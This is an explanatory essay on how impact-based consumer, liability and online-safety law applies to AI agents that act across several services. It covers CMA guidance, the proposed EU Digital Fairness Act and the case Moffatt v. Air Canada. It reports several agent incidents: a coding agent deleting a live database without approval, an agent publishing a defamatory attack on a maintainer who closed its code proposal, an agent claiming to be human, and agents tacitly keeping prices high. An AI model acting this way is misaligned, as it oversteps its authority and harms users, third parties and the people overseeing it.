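# Impact-based regulation and AI agents that act across many services

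## What is impact-based regulation, and what does it need in order to work?

Impact-based regulation imposes legal duties based on how people are affected, whatever technology caused the effect. Consumer protection law is the most familiar example. A business that misleads a customer about a price breaks the law whether it does so through a salesperson, a web page or software. Product liability law, which makes companies pay for damage caused by their defective products, works similarly. So, with some qualifications, does online safety law, which requires websites and apps to protect people from illegal or harmful content. All three apply whether or not AI was involved.

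AI agents make this kind of law harder to apply. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and acts on outside services with little human approval. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026) opens with an agent that switches a person's car insurer, rebooks a holiday at a lower price and orders running shoes overnight while the person sleeps. Such an agent is called a personal agent because it acts for an individual through that individual's accounts. The article says Walmart, Amazon and Target already offer shopping research tools and agent modes, and are racing to automate the transactions as well. One errand can involve several companies' software, and the harm can occur on a service whose owner had nothing to do with the agent. It is an open question whether anyone can then be held responsible under a law that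 starts from the harm.

"Impact-based" is only a description. No statute defines it, and related terms are not much better defined. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, distinguish "tech-neutral" regulation, which governs activities and consequences, from "tech-specific" regulation, which governs particular technical implementations. Impact-based regulation is roughly the part of tech-neutral regulation that deals with consequences. The opposite term, technology-based regulation, means law whose duties depend on the kind of system a company makes or uses. It also has an older meaning. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, use it for rules that prescribe the equipment or methods a firm must adopt. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out that people use even "AI regulation" loosely, applying it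 both to the British government's non-binding "pro-innovation approach" and to the EU AI Act, which carries fines.

The closest thing to an official statement of the idea comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the CMA wrote that recent enforcement shows that what matters most is "the effects on consumer decision‑making, not the novelty of the technology". Its example was websites that rush shoppers with false claims of urgency. The CMA could act against these websites without a special law on web design because British law already forbade businesses to mislead or pressure consumers by any means.

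### What sets off the duty

Many lawmakers have started from something other than harm when regulating AI. The EU AI Act sorts AI systems and models into categories and attaches obligations to each, though several of the categories depend on intended use. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a more purely technical trigger. It would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. But a company whose model fell below the computing threshold would have had no duty under the bill, however dangerous the model was.

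*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly such a threshold can fail. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gained much of its ability from the computing power it used while answering, and a smaller model called o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved point, it is unclear whether the repeated work should count twice.

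Technical triggers also encourage evasion. Wang and colleagues point to EU legislation on genetically modified organisms, which targets crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. This gave them crops with the traits they wanted, outside the rules, and the risks may be as great or greater. Wang and colleagues would still allow technical triggers as a last resort, where a tech-neutral rule is impractical, the risk is severe and comes from the technology itself, and the rule's benefits outweigh the damage it does. That seems right for catastrophes, since compensation is not much use after an irreversible disaster.

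Use-based regulation is easier to confuse with impact-based regulation. It sets duties according to what someone uses AI for, such as hiring or lending. One example is Colorado's AI Act, which *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) treats as the signature law on biased automated decisions. As enacted in May 2024, the Act required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to run risk management programmes and impact assessments. These duties apply before a system has harmed anyone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises use-based regimes because, in practice, many of them add procedures in advance instead of simply enforcing the law after someone is harmed. It also raises a problem that impact-based law shares. If criminals used agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the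 authorities would have to pursue the frauds one by one, and the model's developer might face no consequences.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a third trigger, the company itself. Entity-based regulation covers a developer because of characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research, much as banks and insurers are regulated because of the kind of business they are. The approach suits a field in which, by their estimate, five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both take this approach. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that a smaller company can develop or deploy a highly capable agent and escape these laws entirely. This objection is serious for personal agents, since a small firm can build one around a large firm's model.

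An impact trigger has no such gap, because it covers a small firm with a cheap model as readily as a giant, provided the relevant kind of harm is at stake. It also does more for the people harmed. Kaminski (2023) argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation, the style of most AI-specific law, tends to repair the technology so that its use can continue, and is not usually designed to compensate injured people. Product liability law is designed to compensate them. An article in Lawfare explains that regulators of drugs and medical devices set safety requirements before a sale, while liability comes after the harm and relies on injured people to sue. They don't have to wait for a regulator to act, but a person who has lost a few hundred euros will rarely sue.

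Impact-based law can also apply before harm occurs. Online safety law, for example, requires platforms to assess and reduce risks in advance. It is impact-based because its duties exist to prevent a particular effect on people, whatever produced the content.

### The five parts of an impact-based law

An impact-based law needs five things to work: a harm that triggers it, a duty-holder, a standard the duty-holder must meet, proof that the duty-holder failed to meet it, and a remedy, such as compensation or a fine. The duty-holder is the person or organisation that bears the obligation.

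The standard a regulation sets determines how much an agent's unpredictability matters. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish outcome duties from care duties. An outcome duty is an obligation to achieve a result, and the reason for failing is, at least in theory, irrelevant. A care duty is an obligation to take reasonable steps towards a result. European data protection law imposes outcome duties. For example, the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that a poorly understood model had caused the problem. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because whoever deploys such a system and acts on its output is responsible for it.

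Online safety law imposes duties of care. A platform that assessed its risks properly and took proportionate measures may have met its duty even if a user saw illegal content. An outcome duty therefore holds the duty-holder responsible for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while a care duty may excuse behaviour that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The two duties differ less in practice than on paper, because regulators publish guidance, go easier on firms that follow it, and find it hard to justify heavy penalties for isolated failures. Reed and colleagues conclude that outcome duties end up requiring something like "due diligence", which is still stricter than reasonable care.

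In outline, and leaving aside many differences between countries, the three bodies of law look like this:

| Body of law | Harm | Duty-holder | Standard | Proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Deception of a consumer, or undue pressure | The business that deals with the consumer | Mostly an outcome duty: do not mislead | The practice was misleading and likely to affect a decision | Fines, sometimes compensation |
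| Product liability | Injury or damage from a defective product | The manufacturer, often others in the chain of supply | Outcome duty: no defect, however careful the maker was | A defect, the damage, and a causal link between them | Compensation |
| Online safety | Exposure to illegal content, or children's exposure to harmful content | The service on which users come across other users' content | Care duty: assess the risks and reduce them | The provider's assessment or safeguards fell short | Orders and fines from a regulator |

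The duty-holder column is less technology-neutral than the harm column. "Manufacturer" presupposes a product. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act defines the services it covers by how they work, as internet services on which one user may encounter what another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A law can address a harm regardless of the technology involved and still assign duties on the assumption that businesses are organised as they were when legislators passed it.

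### Someone to address

The central difficulty is that a law can apply regardless of the technology, but it must still identify who has to comply. Usually this is clear from the harm, since a shop is responsible for a false price and a manufacturer for an exploding kettle. It is nearly as clear when a business uses an agent to deal with its own customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), in its March text, states that businesses are responsible for an agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. This guidance works because a business chose to have the agent deal with the public. It is much less useful when a consumer sends her own agent to the shop.

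Regulators could more easily decide whom to regulate if one party both understood the risk and could control it. Reed and colleagues think that regulation has always relied on such a party, and that the AI supply chain has none. The company that trained the model knows its weaknesses but not what people will do with it. The company that adapts the model for a purpose is often smaller and less technically able, yet its choices shape the setting in which the harm occurs. The user knows the most about the purpose but the least about the model's weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that it complicates lawsuits because the user may not have fully chosen the path that led to the harm, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

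Courts have long held people liable in negligence for harm that nobody intended, so The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* overstates its case when it says that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harmful result. The article is more accurate about consumer law, much of which assumes a human buyer who receives disclosures and exercises judgment before paying.

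Several parties could be the duty-holder. The model developer is the company that trains the AI model an agent runs on. The agent provider is the company or project that turns a model into an agent and offers it to others. The agent may reach another company's service, such as an airline's booking system, through a connector, which is software that lets the agent operate that service. The connector's maker may be yet another company. The agent may also use a sub-agent, which is another agent that does part of the task.

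The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to use under its own authority. Reed and colleagues use the word differently, for companies in the middle of the chain that adapt a model, much as an agent provider does. The AI Act's definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so "AI Act deployer" is the safer phrase for that sense. An affected third party is someone harmed by an agent they neither used nor agreed to deal with.

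One company can hold several of these roles. When a model developer sells its own agent, for example, there are fewer candidates for the law to address. The chain can also be much longer. Curl and Rozenshtein map seven stages at which a law might intervene, from chip designers through cloud and data suppliers to end users. They advise identifying the harm as precisely as possible and then targeting the actor best placed to prevent it. For an agent that works across many services, the hard part is determining which actor that is.

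### Mara's case

In a hypothetical example, Mara asks her personal agent to fix her trip and tidy her accounts. One company provides the agent, a second developed the model it runs on, a third provides the connector it uses to reach outside services, and a fourth supplies a sub-agent that it engages.

The agent buys a non-refundable flight for the wrong date, which costs Mara 640 euros. It deletes her private photo archive, which costs 1,200 euros to restore. It also posts a false accusation against a small hotel, which loses 5,000 euros in bookings.

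Mara chose to use an agent, but the hotel, which has the largest loss, is an affected third party. The hotel's lost bookings and the money spent on the useless ticket are pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The archive is harder to classify because legal systems differ on whether private data counts as property.

Mara asked for help with her trip and her accounts, but she did not ask for a flight on that date, the removal of her photographs or a post about the hotel. Nobody has yet established whether each mistake came from the model, the agent provider's software, the connector or the sub-agent. The businesses that sold the ticket, stored the photographs and published the post had not hired any of the four companies.

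## How can an agent's action have no single deployer or interface?

To Mara, her agent is one product with one chat window, but a different company may be in charge of each of the several steps between her request and the wrong ticket. Those companies also see different parts of the errand. The airline sees the purchase but not the request behind it, and the agent provider knows the request but may never learn that the date was wrong.

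### From request to effect

The agent starts by planning. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes an agent's core as one or more AI models plus "scaffolding", the software that coordinates their inputs and outputs. The DRCF brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, but the paper is not a statement of policy. The model developer controls the model, the agent provider controls the scaffolding, and Mara controls little more than the goal, "Fix my trip", which leaves the software to work out whether the trip needs a new flight. How much of the plan she can see depends on the agent provider. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found that 10 show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, while another 6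 show only a summary of the reasoning.

The agent needs credentials, such as a password or a digital key, to do anything on another company's service. Mara supplies them, but the outside service decides which kinds exist. Railway, which hosts other businesses' software and data, offers four levels of access, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its employee Abdelwahab. The broadest covers a customer's entire account, and the narrowest covers only what the user has explicitly allowed. A broad credential lets an agent do more damage by mistake. Checking that a credential is valid doesn't show the service whether Mara or her agent is using it.

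The agent then acts, often through a connector. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard from the AI company Anthropic that 20 of the 30 agents in the Index support. Whoever makes the connector decides which actions it offers. Railway, for example, makes its own connector, which has a fixed list of actions and lets the user choose which projects an agent may access. The five browser agents in the Index can act without a connector by clicking and typing on web pages as a person would, so no connector maker decides which actions are available to them.

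If the agent uses sub-agents, it splits the errand among them. The DRCF gives the example of a travel system in which a supervising agent sends an agent to book flights only after others have booked the accommodation. The supervising agent's provider sets the rules for choosing sub-agents, but the software makes the choice. Each sub-agent's provider may see only its own part of the work, such as an order for a ticket on a certain date, and have no way to tell that Mara wanted a different date.

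Finally, the outside service carries out the request. It controls whether a purchase or deletion takes effect immediately and whether anyone can reverse it. The user may find out only afterwards. The DRCF points out that an agent can compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes the process hard for the user to follow. Staufer and colleagues found that two of the agents they studied, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun.

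### When one company runs the agent

This division of labour matters much less if one company does most of the work. *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, in partnership with the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic had trained the model, and it published part of the agent's instructions. The agent lost money and at one point claimed to be human. Anthropic later recounted that it also sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss after employees goaded it. Anyone with a complaint about the agent would have known to take it to Anthropic.

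Anthropic added more agents in the next phase. The technology news site The Decoder reports that an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash supervised Claudius and another agent, Clothius, while Andon Labs handled logistics. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, though overall results were mixed. Anthropic still ran the whole arrangement, so the extra agents made it no harder to identify the responsible company. Identifying who is responsible becomes hard when the agents, or the parts of one agent, belong to parties who don't answer to each other.

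### Several suppliers behind one brand

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor was working on a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that the rental firms lost access to customer records and bookings. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway, which hosted the data, restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The makers of a television show seem to have fared worse. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*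 (Tom's Hardware) describes an agent wiping a finished season from a production server.

Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion. Anysphere makes Cursor, according to Cursor's *Terms of Service*, and the model inside it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS was using the agent, and the damage happened on a service run by Railway. Even reporters confused these roles. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib described Cursor as Railway's product. A motorist who lost a booking would probably have had trouble telling the companies apart too.

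It is hard to blame only one of the four. The agent broke a rule against taking destructive actions without the user's approval. It later wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but a model's account of its actions after the event is weak evidence of why it took them. The agent used a valid credential, so Railway's system carried out the deletion as it would have for any of the customer's own software. That credential gave access to the whole account, far more than the task required. Even Abdelwahab, whose employer had an interest in blaming the agent, concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the options for narrower access obvious. PocketOS had let an agent work where it could access such a credential. Crane blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards.

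The case also shows how an agent can have no single interface. An interface is the point at which a person or a program operates a service. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. The agent sent its request through an interface for software, where deletion was immediate. A regulator who had inspected only the website would have found the safeguard but not learned that the software interface lacked it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface.

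PocketOS was the deployer, since it had chosen the agent and given it access, but it was also a victim. The rental firms and their customers were affected third parties, and they would naturally turn first to the business they had paid. Whether PocketOS could pass the cost on to its suppliers depends partly on what it could prove. The suppliers can also change while the brand stays the same. The website The State of AI reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026, and that OpenAI responded by giving Cursor 76 days' notice that it would stop supplying its models.

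Business customers can also help make an agent. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model.

### Agents that meet at run time

In the PocketOS case, someone had picked every supplier before the agent started work. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard from Google, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks while the job is under way.

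Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, imagines one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's. The harm comes from their interaction, not from any one agent's output. Mara's ticket could easily have gone wrong this way. Suppose she wanted to fly on 4 May, and her agent wrote the date as 04/05, in the European order. The sub-agent read it in the American order and bought a ticket for 5 April. Each agent followed a normal convention, and no person chose to put the two together. Srinivasan adds that the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf, and that exchanges between agents usually go unrecorded. Proposals for reform often begin with traceability for this reason.

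It is less clear how often this happens. Srinivasan gives no real case of harm. At the end of 2025, only 6 of the 30 agents in the Index supported Agent2Agent, and all 6 were business platforms, so support was not yet common among personal agents. A system with many agents may also involve only one company. In an example from the DRCF, the insurer Allianz uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food. Allianz launched the whole system, and a customer whose claim is rejected can complain to Allianz.

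The DRCF accepts that limited transparency in systems of several agents, combined with errors that spread from one agent to the next, can make it harder to establish who is responsible. Its four regulators also agree that existing British law applies to agents. Companies therefore still have legal duties, but the authorities may struggle to find the company that breached them.

### An operator nobody can identify

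Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an account on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small improvement to it. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that Shambaugh closed it. The agent behind the account, which went by MJ Rathbun, then published an attack on him. It had gone through his earlier contributions to build a story of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. At that point the agent was still active and nobody had claimed responsibility for it.

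The operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh describes what he learned in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that anyone may download and modify. The operator had given it its own accounts and switched it between models from several companies, so that no one company saw everything it was doing. The operator called the project a kind of social experiment and claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator never explained why.

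Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. He favors the first explanation for many reasons, including speed. The code proposal, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But nobody can question the operator about their account, and Shambaugh had no record of the agent's activity outside GitHub. If his preferred explanation is right, the DRCF was already out of date when it wrote, a month later, that agents able to start and coordinate work without constant prompting were still mostly theoretical.

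The uncertainty about autonomy may matter less legally than it seems. Even in the most autonomous version of events, the deployer is the person who set the agent up, gave it accounts and left it running. Shambaugh didn't have that person's name. He found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt.

The companies involved were poor substitutes. Each model developer had seen only fragments. OpenClaw's makers did not need to know who was using their software. GitHub saw the most, since the agent did everything through it, but GitHub had neither built nor deployed the agent. Mara's hotel is better off than Shambaugh in one respect. Mara used her own accounts, so the hotel may be able to trace the accusation to her.

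### Many agents, each acting reasonably

MJ Rathbun did something that a person would have recognised as wrong. The DRCF warns that harm can also arise across a network of agents when each one appears harmless. In its main example, sellers' agents may learn to keep prices high together, even though no seller told them to or made an agreement with a rival. Customers then pay more, and an investigator who examines any one agent may see only sensible reactions to the market.

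The same thing could happen without any learning. A hotel might have 20 rooms and a booking site that lets customers hold a room for an hour for free. Twenty personal agents each hold a room while they compare prices, as a careful shopper would want. The hotel appears full, so guests who would have booked go elsewhere, and when the first 20 agents release their rooms, another 20 take their place. The hotel loses money even though none of the users has done anything unreasonable.

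Real evidence of this kind of harm is harder to find, but one experiment comes fairly close. Anthropic's *Project Deal* set up a one-week marketplace for the company's San Francisco employees, in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. AI Directory reports that 69 people took part, each with a $100 budget, and that the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In the version that counted, everyone had the same advanced model. In the others, run for research, people with more advanced models got better results without any agent having to cheat, and participants did not seem to notice the difference. This is a mild disadvantage, not an injury, and Anthropic could detect it only because it ran every agent and could compare the results. In an open market, where agents have different owners, no participant could make that comparison.

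### What outsiders can find out

Someone injured by an agent, or a website operator dealing with an unwelcome one, would first ask whose agent it was. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the best available guide to how often they could find out. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information about each from public sources and correspondence with the makers.

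For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to their customers. Only 7 agents publish stable identifiers that let a website check where a visitor comes from. Another 6 send labels resembling those of Google's Chrome browser, which makes them look like ordinary human traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm that they came from that product but doesn't identify the person who set the task.

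Some makers defend agents that blend in with human visitors. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, and agents that run errands for users often ignore it. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant" and so needn't obey rules for crawlers. Amazon objected that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. It threatened legal action and then sued. Perplexity's argument has some force when an agent only reads a page, but it is weaker when the agent buys or posts something, because a shop or hotel may then need to know who is bound by the transaction.

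Makers disclose even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Makers published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only 4 agents had safety documentation specific to the agent rather than the model inside it. Documentation of the model alone is a poor guide to an agent's risks, which also depend on which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without approval. Almost all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a regulator could learn a lot about the models by examining three companies, but much less about the agents that others had built on them.

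These figures measure what companies disclose about their agents, not how the agents behave. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a maker may have safeguards that it hasn't published. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The Index also favours large and established products. It omits Cursor because Staufer and colleagues left out tools that only write code, and OpenClaw because it came to wide attention only after their cut-off date.

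## Is a business answerable for what its agent says and does to consumers?

The responsible company is much easier to find when a business uses an agent to deal with its own customers, because the customers already know which business it is. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, although the software in it was a chatbot that could only answer questions.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother's death, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website said that Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it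 was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for all of it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

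The case is well known but has limited value as a precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which meant that the airline had failed to take reasonable care. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. That defence is usually much weaker under consumer protection law.

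### When consumer protection law applies

Consumer protection law applies only where there is a trader, a consumer and a commercial practice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines all three, and British law still uses much the same concepts. A trader is anyone acting for the purposes of a business, trade, craft or profession, including someone who acts on another trader's behalf. A consumer is an individual acting for other purposes. A commercial practice is anything a trader does, says or leaves out in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, points out that this last definition largely determines the Directive's scope.

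The current rules cover most of what a shop's agent might do. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, those rules apply before, during and after a transaction, and they cover traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it. A shop therefore engages in a commercial practice when its agent recommends a sofa, takes the order or turns down a refund.

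But the definitions leave out some of those an agent can hurt. In Mara's case, the hotel that lost bookings is a business, and Mara was not trading when her agent posted the accusation, so the hotel would have to rely on some other law.

In addition to having all three elements, the practice must be unfair. The Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices, along with a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A false statement is misleading if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take, such as buying a ticket.

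The trader's intentions and precautions often make no difference. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Team4 Travel, an Austrian agency that had said in its brochure that certain ski hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had guaranteed this in their contracts with the agency but broke them. The court held that the brochure could be unlawfully misleading even if the agency had taken all the care expected of a professional. In 2015 it went further in a case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. The mistake cost him less than 20 euros. The court held that it didn't matter that UPC had misled only one person, that it had not meant to, or that he could have found the right date himself.

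Under these rulings, Moffatt would not have needed to show that Air Canada was careless, and the correct page elsewhere on the website would not have protected the airline from liability. The Team4 ruling is particularly useful for cases about agents because the false information resulted from another company's failure. A shop that buys its agent from a software supplier is in a similar position.

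The trader's care still matters in some cases. Under the Directive's general clause, which covers practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive, a regulator must show that the trader fell short of "professional diligence", roughly the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect. British law also gives a trader facing criminal prosecution a defence if someone else caused the breach and the trader took all reasonable precautions. A shop with a faulty agent from a reputable supplier might use that defence against prosecution, but not against the civil powers that the CMA normally uses.

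### The British guidance

The CMA holds businesses responsible for their agents as it does for their employees. It has also advised them on how to stay within the law, with examples ranging from marketing campaigns to refunds. In its March text, it told businesses to test an agent before using it, monitor it afterwards and correct it quickly when it goes wrong. A business that buys an agent from another company should check that the supplier has taken these steps, or it may break the law.

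The CMA was clear that the business is ultimately responsible if the agent does something illegal, even though this advice sounds like a care duty. Following the advice makes a breach less likely and might reduce a fine, but a misleading answer is still unlawful.

The CMA's monitoring advice is hard to apply. It wanted a human "in the loop" who actively checks that the agent is making correct decisions, but in its example of a refund agent, it asked for someone with appropriate experience to review exchanges with customers regularly. These are quite different amounts of work for a company whose agent handles thousands of requests a day. A weekly review might reveal that the agent has been ignoring the company's extended returns policy, but only after some customers have given up on their refunds.

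Under the CMA's test, businesses have to label an agent as AI only if knowing that they were dealing with AI rather than a person might affect people's decisions. This puts the obligation on the business that deals with the consumer, which makes sense because the makers of business agents generally leave disclosure to the businesses that buy them. The CMA also warned businesses against exaggerating what their AI can do.

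In one of its examples, an agent works beyond the trader's own website, running a marketing campaign and dealing with social media influencers, who must label paid endorsements. If the agent does not consistently require the labels, or check for them, the business has to fix the problem. The trader could still be responsible for a misleading post even though it would appear on another company's platform and under another person's name. The trader's legal position therefore does not depend on a single interface, provided a trader is still promoting something.

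RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding. The binding rules are in legislation, above all the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken consumer law, order it to compensate customers and fine it, without going to court first. This makes the threat of enforcement much more credible than it would be if each customer had to sue over a small loss.

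The CMA has used these powers fairly often. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) counts 20 investigations up to October 2026, including new ones into Ryanair, Microsoft and Trainline. Between April and October 2026, the CMA settled 7 cases, imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. These sums are small compared with the maximum fine of 10% of worldwide turnover, so the maximum doesn't indicate what a company will usually pay.

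The CMA revised its guidance on agents on 30 October 2026, the same day the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which describes how four UK regulators were preparing for personal agents. The revision did not change the CMA's basic position. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United Kingdom on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to agents as to any other product or service.

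### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive remains the main EU law on this subject, but its replacement is under discussion. The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) stressed the next day that the proposal is not yet law and that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had yet to take positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after the final text comes into force.

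The proposal would keep the substance of the Directive but turn it into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state instead of through 27 sets of national rules. The change would let the Commission itself enforce the law against some widespread breaches, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal also sets specific duties for software that makes contracts. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would apply to any trader that offers consumers such software, including a retailer's own shopping assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, consumers would have to choose between confirming every contract, confirming only some (such as those above a certain price) and letting the software act alone. They could change this choice at any time. Financial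 services would be exempt.

If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen full autonomy. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the aim is to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". The rule suits an independent agent that earns commission from certain shops. It is harder to apply to a shop's own assistant, because there is no outside merchant to have a conflict with, although the shop profits from every sale the assistant makes.

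Article 26 would make consumer law somewhat less technology-neutral, because its duties depend on whether software can make decisions and enter contracts without human intervention. But the Commission didn't tie the definition to the EU AI Act. According to Dolejš, the law firm Bristows thinks the definition could cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, so a company probably couldn't avoid these duties by insisting that its product wasn't AI. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal respects technological neutrality and whether it would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

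The more general parts of the proposal could matter just as much to a business with an agent. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A chat window on a shop's website would presumably count as part of its interface. It is less clear that the article would cover an agent that contacts customers through someone else's messaging app, but the ban on misleading practices would still apply to what the agent told them.

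Existing EU law gives only limited help to customers who cannot get past an agent. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that a business using a chatbot must also provide traditional contact channels, such as a postal address and telephone number. But consumers have no general right to insist on speaking to a person.

### The American rules

In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, deception requires a representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business intended to mislead anyone.

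Unfairness is a separate ground with a three-part test:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

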